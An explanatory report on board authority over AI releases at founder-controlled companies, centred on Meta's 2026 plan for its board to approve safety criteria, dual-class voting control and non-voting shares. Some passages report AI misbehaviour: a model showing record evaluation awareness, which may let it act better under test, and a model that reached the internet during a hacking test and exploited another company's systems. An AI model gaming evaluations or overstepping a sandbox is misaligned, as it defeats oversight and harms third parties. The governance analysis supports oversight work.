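# Board authority over AI safety at founder-controlled technology companies

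## How boards work and how founders keep control of them

Shareholders elect a board of directors to run a company. Board authority over AI safety is the board's power to set the conditions an AI model must meet before the company releases it, and to hold back a model that fails them. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, announced that Meta's board would approve the company's written safety criteria for releases and review each release against them. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors. Whether a board can restrain the person who elects it depends on company law and on how AI developers decide to release a model.

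### Shareholders, directors and executives

Delaware law matters most here because many large American companies are incorporated there. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a commentary for law students, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law and says that the board, not the stockholders, has full power over management. A company's founding document, the certificate of incorporation, can make exceptions and give some of the board's powers to someone else.

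Executives run the company day to day. The bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses them and how long they serve, so a board can normally dismiss a chief executive. Shareholders elect and remove directors, change the bylaws, and vote on a short list of large matters such as mergers. Even a shareholder with nearly all the votes cannot, as a shareholder, order the release of an AI model, but can influence the decision by choosing directors. When a founder is a shareholder, a director and the chief executive, outsiders often find it hard to tell which role the founder is acting in.

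Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Under the Delaware Code, the candidates with the most votes (a plurality) win unless the company's own documents set a different rule, so a candidate with no opponent can win with a single vote. When a director leaves between meetings, the remaining directors can usually pick the replacement.

Holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. Some companies make this harder by dividing the board into two or three classes whose terms end in different years. Shareholders can then remove a director only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the certificate also allows removal without cause. With three equal classes, someone who holds a majority of the votes would need two annual meetings to replace most of the board. That person may be able to act sooner by changing the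 bylaws, which normally fix the number of directors, to add seats and reserve the right to fill them, if the certificate does not prevent it. Where the certificate lets one class of shares elect particular directors, only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause, even if someone else holds a majority of the company's total votes.

Boards do much of their work through committees. Under the Delaware Code, a committee consists of one or more directors, and the board may give it nearly all of its own powers. A committee cannot change the bylaws, and it cannot approve or recommend to shareholders a matter on which the law requires their vote, apart from the election or removal of directors. None of these limits concerns AI models, so a board could give a committee of three directors full authority over releases, and two of them could stop a launch. Because committee members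 must be directors, a panel of outside experts cannot exercise the board's powers unless the certificate of incorporation grants them.

Few directors could test an AI model themselves. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts the company chose with reasonable care. A safety committee can therefore lawfully rely on information from management alone, even when those managers want to launch the model.

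### Which document outranks which

The durability of a board's power over safety depends on which document grants it. The certificate of incorporation ranks highest. The bylaws, which are the standing rules on meetings, elections and offices, rank second and may not conflict with the certificate. Board resolutions, the recorded decisions of the directors, must comply with both. A committee charter, which lists a committee's duties and powers, normally takes effect through a board resolution and has the same rank.

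| Document | Who can change it | What a founder with most of the votes can do |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | The board proposes a change, then holders of a majority of all outstanding votes must agree; a class of shares that the change would harm votes separately too | Block almost any change, but make one only with the board's cooperation |
| Bylaws | Shareholders; also the board, if the certificate allows it | Change them alone |
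| Committee charter | The board | Elect directors who will change it |
| Board resolution | Usually a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting | Elect directors who will reverse it |

Under the Delaware Code, a company's certificate of incorporation can give the board power over the bylaws, but it cannot take that power away from the shareholders. According to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 109*, most certificates give the board this power, and shareholders and directors sometimes adopt conflicting bylaws. The certificate can also require larger majorities than usual for particular decisions.

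Under the Delaware Code, the board must adopt a resolution that sets out an amendment to the certificate and declares it advisable before shareholders can vote on it. A founder therefore cannot start the process alone, even with a large majority of the votes, and the board needs shareholder approval for all but minor changes, such as a new company name. If a safety committee rests on a board resolution, a majority of the directors can dissolve it. Directors who wanted to write their safety powers into the certificate, so that a later board could not remove them alone, would need the founder's votes.

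### How a minority of the capital becomes a majority of the votes

The Delaware Code lets a company issue several classes of shares, with full, limited or no voting rights. Technology companies that do this commonly use dual-class shares. The public can buy one class, which carries one vote per share, and the founder keeps another, which carries more votes per share.

Larkfield, an invented company, has 100 million shares. Investors and employees hold 85 million Class A shares with one vote each. The founder holds 15 million Class B shares with ten votes each, and so owns 15% of the capital but casts 150 million of the 235 million votes, or about 64%. When a certificate of incorporation gives shares unequal votes, Delaware law counts majorities by votes, not shares. The founder alone can therefore fill every seat at the annual election and, if the board is not divided into classes, remove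 any director between elections.

A founder can keep control with an even smaller stake. If the founder holds all the ten-vote shares, and these make up a fraction *f* of all shares, the founder has a majority when 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, which means *f* must be above one eleventh, or about 9.1%. With *k* votes per share, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1). If Larkfield issued 50 million more Class A shares to pay for data centers, the founder's share of the capital would fall to 10% and the founder's share of the votes to about 53%, still a majority. If Larkfield issued nonvoting shares instead, the founder would keep 64% of the votes.

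Outside shareholders in such a company can do little more than express a view. If holders of 80% of the Class A shares back a proposal for stronger safety oversight and the founder votes against it, the proposal gets 29% of the vote and fails. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through this kind of share structure.

Stock exchanges relax some board requirements for controlled companies. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, a company may count as controlled under Nasdaq's listing rules if one person or group has more than half of the voting power. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, meaning directors with no material tie to management, or a compensation committee made up of them. Larkfield would qualify. It could still choose an independent majority, which would reassure many readers of its annual report, but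 the founder's vote would have elected every one of those directors.

Unless the certificate forbids it, the Delaware Code allows shareholders to act by signing a written consent, without a meeting, advance notice or a vote. The signers must hold as many votes as the action would need at a meeting where every share voted. At Larkfield that means more than 117.5 million votes, and the founder has 150 million. The company must notify the other shareholders promptly, but only after the fact. Consent that is less than unanimous can replace the annual election only if every seat up for election is vacant and the consent fills them all, but a founder who can remove the whole board can create those vacancies first. If Larkfield's board has no classes, the founder could dismiss the directors and name their successors on the same day.

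### Safety criteria and frontier safety frameworks

AI developers already write down safety criteria, mostly in frontier safety frameworks. In these published documents, a developer sets risk thresholds for its most capable models and commits to certain steps when a model reaches one. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares their frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how the state is implementing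 the law.

A typical framework starts from a threat model, a plausible path from a model's abilities to severe harm. The most common threat models involve help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The developer then sets a capability threshold along the path. One of Anthropic's, in the version that METR compared, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, show whether it has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer must add safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run it. Others limit what users can get out of the model, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests or by monitoring its outputs. If the safeguards fall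 short, the developer must hold back the release and, in more serious cases, stop development.

METR found that all twelve company frameworks include deployment safeguards, but only nine include capability thresholds and conditions for halting a deployment, and only eight include conditions for halting development.

The criteria also differ in how much they leave to judgment. Magic, which builds coding models, set a numerical threshold. Once a model scores above 50% on a programming test called LiveCodeBench, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. Microsoft prefers qualitative levels, from low to critical, because they are more flexible while the science is young. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A board that approves criteria this general decides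 less than it may appear to, because someone must still judge what is sufficient for each model.

Developers also revise their criteria, and all twelve frameworks provide for updates. METR's comparison covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's running index, *Published company policies*, already lists version 3.1. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came near the critical threshold for cyber capability. A rewrite at such a moment can tighten the rules or loosen them. If executives can amend a framework after directors approve it, that approval gives the directors little control.

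### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages for a model. During research, the company keeps the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model while the company tests its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. External deployment is the model's release, after which the safeguards must withstand misuse at scale. Developers also evaluate models during this process. Microsoft, for example, first assesses a model during pre-training, the longest phase of training, then again when that phase ends and before deployment, and it examines any model with frontier capabilities more deeply.

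A board could step in at four points on this path:

- **Setting the criteria**, ideally before anyone knows how the model in question will score.
- **Checking compliance**, which means asking whether staff ran the evaluations properly and whether the results meet the criteria.
- **Stopping a release**, or delaying it, or attaching conditions to it.
- **Governing internal use**, which begins before the release and may go on for months without one.

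At most of the companies whose rules METR quotes on this point, executives decide whether to release a model. Amazon's senior leadership makes a "go/no-go" decision. Cohere's chief executive has delegated final authority to the chief scientist. At Microsoft the decision belongs to executive officers or their delegates, and under the Meta framework that METR compared, it belonged to a leadership team. Naver, a South Korean internet company, is the exception, because its board or the risk management committee has the final word on AI risks that a working group brings to it. At Magic, staff must tell the board of directors at once when a model passes a threshold and must report to it every quarter, but this doesn't give the directors a decision to make. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board" that, despite its name, is not a board of directors but a group made up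 of the chief responsible AI officer, two other managers and the general counsel.

A company can delay a release instead of approving or rejecting it outright. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to build stronger protections against hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might delay the release further if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. A board with authority over releases would also want to decide in January whether that progress was good enough.

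Directors whose authority begins at the release decision have no say over a model's internal use, a gap that is easy to miss. A model that automates AI research, or that acts against its developers' intentions, could do harm without any outside user. For models that cross its thresholds for AI research, Google DeepMind's framework requires the responsible body inside the company to accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is tolerable, before large-scale internal use as well as before release. For misuse by outsiders, it requires a safety case only before external deployment. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review risks before they use a model extensively inside the company, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

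### Advice, review, approval and veto

Announcements about AI oversight tend to use these four words loosely, though they describe very different powers.

| Grade | What the body can do | If it objects | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give an opinion, often only on request | Executives may go ahead | Executives may go ahead |
| Review | Examine the evidence as of right and record a conclusion | Executives may go ahead, against a recorded objection | Executives may have to wait for the review to end, but need no consent |
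| Approval | Say yes or no | The release stops | The release stops |
| Veto | Say no | The release stops | The release goes ahead |

A board that can only advise or review leaves the decision with the executives, while one with approval or veto power can block it. If a release needs approval, management must bring it to the directors and wait. Under a veto, the release goes ahead unless the directors object, so they must learn of it in time and be willing to speak up. This is difficult for directors who may meet only a few times a year.

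A board that wanted a real veto over AI safety decisions could borrow the terms of a Delaware rule on deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Other shareholders may sue over such a deal on the ground that its terms are unfair. Under the Delaware Code, one way to protect most such deals is to have a committee of at least two disinterested directors approve them. The committee's members must know the material facts, and the board must have expressly given the committee authority to negotiate the deal and to reject it, not just to comment on it.

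A board can have more authority over some matters than others. In Zuckerberg's announcement, the board approves the general criteria but reviews individual model releases, and "approves" implies more authority than "reviews."

A founder who holds a majority of the votes can overturn a board committee's veto by replacing the directors. Suppose Larkfield's board passes a resolution that gives a committee of three directors a veto over releases, and the committee blocks a model that the founder, as chief executive, wants to launch. The founder has no right to launch it anyway, but can ask the full board to withdraw the resolution. If the board refuses, the founder can sign a written consent that removes the directors and elects new ones, who then dissolve the committee and clear the model. The default rules allow all of these steps, though they might lead to claims that the directors or the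 founder breached their duties. The other shareholders would also receive notice, the dismissed directors could explain themselves to the press, and some of the staff who ran the evaluations might leave. At a company like Larkfield, the veto's strength therefore depends largely on how much the founder wants to avoid the publicity and departures.

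## Meta's 2026 plan for its board to approve AI safety criteria

Zuckerberg announced the plan in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words dated August 10, 2026. He spends most of it arguing that advanced AI is safest when as many people as possible have it. He worries most that one company, government or AI system could gain more power than anyone else can check.

In one paragraph near the end, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be "a sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, is deployed. Meta is therefore "implementing a governance structure" in which its independent board approves the safety criteria for releasing models and reviews whether each release meets them. He encouraged other labs to adopt something similar and thought an industry-wide version would also help. Axios' *Zuckerberg*, a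 report based partly on an interview with him, mentions the same two powers without adding detail.

### What the wording leaves open

The board appears to have approval power, in the strict sense, over the criteria. Its power over individual releases is less clear, partly because Zuckerberg's sentence is loosely worded. He gave the board the power to "approve" the criteria "and reviewing whether each model release adheres" to them. Axios took this to mean that the directors do the reviewing, which is the natural reading. Read literally, though, the sentence might mean that the directors only approve the criteria and someone else uses them to review releases.

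It isn't clear whether a release would stop if the directors reviewed a model and found that it failed the criteria. Zuckerberg's remark about a sole decision-maker suggests that it should, because a chief executive who could ignore the finding would still be deciding alone. But he didn't mention a board veto. The omission matters less in law than it seems to, because a board ordinarily has power over management. Even before August 2026, Meta's directors could have voted to stop a release. The plan could usefully add a routine that brings every model to the directors, with the evidence, before anyone outside the company can use it.

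However, Zuckerberg did not say that the review would come before a model's release. "Reviewing whether each model release adheres" could describe a check before launch or an audit months later. The timing matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and keep the weights, and Meta cannot recall them if directors find a problem afterward. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that on the day of the essay, Meta announced the release of Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer. Meta also planned to open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a larger model, within weeks. Zuckerberg did not mention in his essay whether directors had reviewed either model.

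Zuckerberg also did not say who will draft the criteria, whether executives can amend them without returning to the board, or what evidence directors will see. He did not promise to publish the criteria or the directors' conclusions. He did not address his own role in the process, although he chairs the board and votes like any other director.

Meta has answered questions like these in writing before. Its *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) set out the powers of a board committee that Meta disbanded in June 2025. The committee could approve or reject management's choice of privacy compliance officers, and only a majority of its members could remove one. It had full access to the company's records and staff, could hire its own advisers at Meta's expense, and had to meet at least once a quarter. Its role in AI development was limited to oversight. A similarly detailed charter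 for AI releases would settle most of what the essay leaves vague, although Meta stated in the 2024 charter that the document was not meant to create legally binding obligations by itself.

### The framework Meta already has

The criteria that reach the board will probably start from Meta's frontier safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta introduced the current version, its second, on April 8, 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. It replaced the *Frontier AI Framework*, which Meta wrote to carry out the commitments it had signed in Seoul in May 2024.

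The current framework begins with catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. For each outcome, Meta's staff and outside experts describe the ways a model might help cause it, called threat scenarios, and list the abilities the model would need. In one cybersecurity scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that expert teams would need a month or more to find, and does so far more cheaply or quickly than anyone could without frontier AI. Meta includes an outcome only if people could not already cause it without general-purpose AI, and only if its effects would be immediate or beyond repair.

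Staff then test the model, usually before adding safeguards, and Meta assigns it to one of three levels:

- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. Meta may deploy it.
- **High:** deploying the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta may deploy it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.
- **Critical:** merely continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it would make one possible in a way that safeguards cannot prevent. Meta may continue development only if catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels.

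The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk run this process and assign the level. Once the safeguards are in place, one passage of the framework lets either of them approve the model, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer, is also responsible for updating the framework. Employees can report violations anonymously, but their reports go to an internal governance team and the same two executives. The framework mentions the board in only one sentence, as overseeing "product and regulatory compliance".

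Board approval of these criteria would be a real change, but phrases such as "substantially contribute" and "sufficient mitigations" would still leave much to the judgment of whoever rates the model. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* of July 9, 2026, Meta judged the model's remaining risk moderate or lower and released the model. A director who saw only that rating would know that the model had passed but little about how close it came to failing.

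The test results may be misleading. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes a finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that the first Muse Spark showed a record level of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize that it is being tested. Under its own framework, Meta treats this ability as a possible step toward losing control of a model, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better there than it does in use. Directors would need someone to explain how far they can trust the scores, preferably someone who does not report to the executives seeking approval.

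The directors would also have to reconcile the framework with Zuckerberg's essay. On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused major trouble. He wanted labs to keep reducing these risks, but to adjust their strategy if "harmful examples" begin to emerge. The framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model that could substantially contribute to such an attack, even if no harmful examples have emerged. Zuckerberg also warned that any policy that delays American releases, even by a month, could let foreign models race ahead. He was writing about government policy, but a director who shared that fear would be reluctant to hold back a model.

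The word "release" also needs a definition. Meta's framework distinguishes closed and open releases from internal, limited and controlled deployments. In a controlled deployment, a percentage of a product's users get the model before it becomes widely available. If the board's review uses the same distinction, it will not cover these trials, which could be large. An average of 3.58 billion people used Meta's apps each day in December 2025, according to the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026), and 1% of that is nearly 36 million. The framework requires a preliminary risk assessment before a trial of a model likely to be more dangerous than earlier ones, but it gives directors no role in the assessment.

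### Models that stay inside the company

The plan covers only releases, so a decision to keep a model inside Meta would not go to the board. Yet in the same essay, Zuckerberg called "leading AI labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves" the most dangerous scenario. He meant that nobody outside could check such a lab, however responsible its reasons sounded.

Zuckerberg expected Meta to use powerful AI internally in any case. He argued that a lab would fall behind unless it devoted substantial computing power to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. He therefore wanted Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while reserving most of that capacity for people's own goals. He also wanted labs to watch the objectives of self-improving systems closely and change course at any sign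 of harmful behavior, but he gave boards no role in that.

This gap matters because, according to Meta's framework, loss of control may be about as likely during internal deployment as during any other kind. The company therefore promises to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use regularly and to send summaries to the relevant authorities "as appropriate". The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for these reports. Sending them to the board as well would take almost no extra work, and the board would learn about a dangerous model before anyone proposed to release it.

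### The directors who would do the reviewing

Meta has twelve directors. The board considers all of them independent except Zuckerberg, although Meta, as a controlled company, could have had fewer independent directors. The table draws on the biographies and independence review in Meta's April 2026 proxy statement. The *Management* page on Meta's investor website listed the same twelve people in July.

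| Director, and year of joining | Main position | Ties to Meta or Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Peggy Alford, 2019 | Chief financial officer of eBay | Ran finance and operations at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, 2017–2019; eBay buys advertising from Meta |
| Marc Andreessen, 2008 | Co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | The firm had a stake in WaveForms AI, which Meta bought in 2025 |
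| John Arnold, 2024 | Co-chair of Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization | None in the independence review |
| Patrick Collison, 2025 | Chief executive of Stripe | Former member of Meta's advisory group; Meta pays Stripe to process payments and invested in an entity in which Collison had a stake |
| John Elkann, 2024 | Chief executive of Exor, an investment company | Stellantis, the carmaker he chairs, buys advertising from Meta |
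| Andrew Houston, 2020 | Chief executive of Dropbox | Meta pays Dropbox for data storage; Dropbox buys advertising |
| Nancy Killefer, 2020 | Retired senior partner at McKinsey | None in the independence review |
| Robert Kimmitt, 2020 | Senior counsel at the law firm WilmerHale | The firm does legal work for Meta, worth less than 4% of its revenue in 2025 |
| Charles Songhurst, 2024 | Technology investor | Former member of Meta's advisory group |
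| Dana White, 2024 | Chief executive of the Ultimate Fighting Championship | Has a sponsorship agreement with Meta and buys advertising |
| Tony Xu, 2022 | Chief executive of DoorDash | DoorDash buys advertising from Meta |
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2004 | Founder, chairman and chief executive of Meta | Holds a majority of the votes |

Most of the business ties are ordinary commerce, and a carmaker's advertising purchases would probably have little effect on how its chairman judges a bioweapons test. The personal ties deserve more attention. Alford held a senior post at Zuckerberg's philanthropic organization and now chairs the committee that alone can recommend board candidates. Andreessen has served on the board with Zuckerberg for 18 years. Both were also defendants in a lawsuit that shareholders brought on the company's behalf and that the parties agreed to settle in November 2025, according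 to Meta's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). None of this proves that either would approve an unsafe model, but the board itself decides which of its members count as independent.

The board has strong experience in running technology companies and in government service. Kimmitt and Killefer both held senior posts at the US Treasury. Meta says Songhurst has experience in AI, mainly as an investor, and Andreessen and Houston have degrees in computing. None of the directors' biographies includes work on AI safety, so they would depend heavily on Meta's staff or on their own advisers.

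The directors would also need time. The full board met eight times in 2025. Of its three standing committees, the audit and privacy committee comes closest to covering AI safety, since it oversees product compliance in generative AI and cybersecurity, along with the company's accounts, taxes and privacy program. The risk and strategy committee weighs growth plans against risks, and met twice in the second half of 2025. Meta now launches AI products more often than the full board met that year. Between July and September 2026 it released Muse Spark 1.1, Muse Glimmer, an AI agent called Muse, and Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" when Meta (2026) reported its quarterly results.

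The independent directors can discuss a release without Zuckerberg because they meet without management at every regular board meeting. Kimmitt, the lead independent director, can also call special meetings and put items on the agenda, so the existing rules would let him convene the board if the safety evidence on a model seemed insufficient.

### What Meta has put in force since August

Nearly four months after the essay, there appears to be no public committee charter, securities filing, revised framework or reported board decision that carries out the plan. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta "is implementing" the structure but set no date. Version 2 of the framework, which predates the essay, still gives release decisions to executives.

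The board may have adopted criteria in private, since directors can do so by resolution without announcing it, and it could already be reviewing models against them. Outsiders would then have to look for evidence in the reports that Meta promises to publish around each major release. Under the framework, these reports must explain the reasons for deploying a model and describe the internal process that recommended deployment, though Meta may redact trade secrets. If a report included the directors' decision, its date and any conditions, readers could tell whether the board acted before the launch.

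### What Meta's executives have done without the board

In September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote on X that each lab should set its own pace of AI development. He was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had supported. As an example of Meta restraining itself, Zuckerberg said it had delayed its Muse agent for several months to ensure the agent's safety and security, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Muse came out in early September, so the delay must have begun before he announced the board plan. His post, quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026), described the delay as part of Meta's "day-to-day work", which makes it sound like an ordinary management decision.

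The delay is evidence in the executives' favor. Zuckerberg had written in August that even a two-month lead over competitors was "incredibly valuable", so by his own estimate Meta gave up a lot by waiting. But this account comes from Zuckerberg himself, who gave it while arguing against outside limits. He did not identify the problems that Meta fixed, the standard that Muse had to meet or the person who decided to wait, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was safety work and how much was ordinary product work.

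He argued that labs have a natural incentive to align their models because people won't use agents that fail to do what they ask. That is plausible for faults that hurt the customer, but less convincing when a model does what its user wants at someone else's expense or harms people who never chose to use it.

On August 5, five days before the essay, Meta disclosed an incident in which one of its models had harmed another company. Irregular, an independent testing company, was measuring the model's hacking ability in a sandbox that should have had no internet access. A Meta spokesperson said that Irregular had misconfigured the test and let the model online, as quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). The model then exploited a security flaw in the other company's systems. Meta did not name the model at first, but *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1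 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cited a report that it was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July.

Two days after the disclosure, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Zuckerberg to ask who at Meta could approve running a model with fewer restrictions on hacking, and whether Meta's staff had watched the tests as they happened (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also requested a detailed timeline, which would help show whether Meta knew about the breach when it released the model. She asked for a reply by September 7. If Meta replied, its answers do not appear to be public.

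OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused similar breaches during testing, so the episode does not show that Meta's executives were unusually careless. But the harm came from a test, so a board that reviews only releases would have had no say in how Meta or Irregular ran it. Under Meta's framework, a major incident is a reason to update a model's published safety report, and a board reviewing the next Muse model could still insist on seeing that update first.

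Meta's record with outside reviewers and safety staff is mixed. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was pressing Meta to join voluntary government reviews of new models, which OpenAI, Google and others had already joined. In the August essay, Zuckerberg went further in one respect, proposing that labs give the government versions of their models during training. Late in June, Meta also hired specialists from Virtue AI, an AI safety startup, including its co-founders. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), a Korean report on a story by the news site Semafor, reported that Meta dismissed them about three months later. A Meta spokesperson blamed a clash of working styles and said the company's AI division remained focused on safety and alignment. Directors who rely on that division for evidence would have good reason to ask who had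 taken over the recruits' work.

### The critics' case and Zuckerberg's reply

The critics Chan and Ortutay quoted the day after the essay was published focused on its larger vision. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, pointed to the recent hacking incidents. He asked why Meta thought it, or anyone, could control something far more capable than people, and he called on governments to facilitate a pause in advanced AI development. If Aguirre is right, better release criteria would not be enough, because building such systems at all is dangerous. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important but thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used its models.

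The most direct objection to the board plan is that Zuckerberg controls director elections. His holding companies had about 56.1% of the shareholder vote in October 2026, according to Meta's *Information Statement* (2026), and all of Meta's directors face election every year. A director who votes against a release therefore needs his support to keep the seat. Directors know this when they vote, so it can influence them even if he threatens no one.

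Zuckerberg anticipated the objection in his essay. He acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, but replied that the chief executives of all frontier labs "currently have extensive authority over model releases". METR's comparison of safety frameworks largely supports this claim. Meta's plan would give its directors a more explicit role than most of those frameworks do. Overruling them would also be awkward for Zuckerberg, since he has said publicly that nobody should decide alone.

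But his reply about who approves a release does not address the objection, which is about who can remove the people who refuse one. At a company without a controlling shareholder, directors can dismiss a chief executive who ignores their decision, and the executive cannot dismiss them. Zuckerberg can dismiss Meta's directors, so if another lab copied the plan word for word, its board could end up with more power over releases than Meta's.

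## Meta's non-voting shares and Zuckerberg's voting control

Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors only while he holds most of the votes, and the cost of AI had begun to put that majority at risk. Every ordinary share Meta sells to pay for data centers carries a vote, so each sale reduces his percentage of the votes. On October 21, 2026, Meta notified shareholders that it would create a class of non-voting shares, which it can sell without weakening his control. Zuckerberg was still negotiating the terms of these shares with three directors in August, when he announced that the board would approve AI safety criteria.

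### Why Meta wanted shares without votes

Meta's public Class A shares carry one vote each, and Zuckerberg's Class B shares carry ten. For years Meta issued Class A shares to employees and bought others back. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the buybacks helped lift his share of the votes from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%. But the buybacks used cash that Meta now wants for AI. Meta spent $26.3 billion on them in 2025, and by October 2026 it had gone four quarters without any. Meanwhile, it recorded $21 billion of stock-based pay in the first nine months of 2026.

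Much larger share sales may follow. In May, management showed the board forecasts that Meta would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that fall (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). Zuckerberg told the three directors he would not support a significant share sale that reduced his voting power. The directors thought Meta had enough capital for its current needs, but they wanted it to raise more before rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic absorbed investors' available money.

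California's Proposition 40, on the ballot in November 2026, added to the pressure by proposing a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' net worth. In *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, Gioino (2026) put Zuckerberg's potential bill at $12 billion. To pay it, he might have to sell Class B shares, which become one-vote Class A shares when sold.

### How Meta approved the new shares

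Meta described the approval in its October information statement, a document that companies send when shareholders have already acted by written consent. It took four steps:

1. A special committee of three directors, Robert Kimmitt, Charles Songhurst and Tony Xu, negotiated with Zuckerberg and unanimously recommended the terms.
2. The full board adopted a new certificate of incorporation that creates Class C shares, which have no votes. It also declared a dividend of one Class C share for every Class A or Class B share.
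3. On October 20, seven holding companies that Zuckerberg controls signed a written consent. Together they held about 56.1% of the votes.
4. Meta notified the other shareholders. The new certificate takes effect on January 19, 2027.

No other shareholder voted, and Meta held no meeting. In the same consent, the holding companies allowed Meta to pay employees in Class C shares.

Only a board can propose a new certificate of incorporation, so the directors had some bargaining power. Zuckerberg could have replaced them with a more willing board, but that would have been a very public way to obtain a personal benefit.

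### How close Zuckerberg was to losing his majority

The holding companies' 315,826,951 Class B shares carry about 3.16 billion votes. If that is 56.1% of the total, all of Meta's shares together carry about 5.63 billion votes. Meta could then issue roughly 690 million new Class A shares, raising the total to 6.32 billion votes, before the holding companies' portion fell to 50%.

Zuckerberg's margin was larger than that, because the seven companies do not hold all his shares. In its April proxy statement, Meta listed 341,823,978 Class B shares under his control, or 60.8% of the votes, and by October his share of the votes was 60.6%. Two of the April holders did not sign the October consent: a personal trust with 3.4 million Class B shares and a company that had pledged 12 million as collateral for debt. Their shares account for more than half of the gap between 56.1% and 60.6%. The rest probably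 reflects shares that moved to other entities he controls, since his total barely changed.

If Zuckerberg holds 60.6% of the votes, Meta could issue about 1.2 billion new voting shares before his share fell to half. Selling them at $580.60 each, a price in his agreement with Meta, would raise about $690 billion, close to the roughly $700 billion that Gerut took from Meta's filing. This limit does not apply to non-voting shares, which would not reduce his share of the votes.

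The tax alone would not have ended his voting control. The special committee concluded that he was "not on the verge of losing voting control", Gioino reported. Dina (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg would be 'paying to serve' under wealth tax, Meta says* that selling enough shares to pay the tax could cut his share of the votes to about 53%. At $580.60 a share, he would need to sell about 21 million Class B shares to pay a $12 billion bill, which would leave him with about 59%. The 53% figure presumably also allows for other taxes, sales or new shares.

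### The Founder Alignment Agreement

Zuckerberg's holdings receive the same dividend as everyone else's, but a contract with Meta, the Founder Alignment Agreement, restricts when he can sell his new shares. He can sell 20% of them at once. To sell any of the other 80%, he must at first also sell or convert a voting share for each one. According to Dina, the agreement releases another 2.5% from this restriction each quarter while he stays in charge. If that percentage refers to all his new shares, the restriction ends after eight years.

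In return, he promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years while he leads the company, except in "material unforeseen circumstances". The agreement also provides for another Class C dividend each time Meta's share price doubles from $580.60, as long as returns average at least 10% a year.

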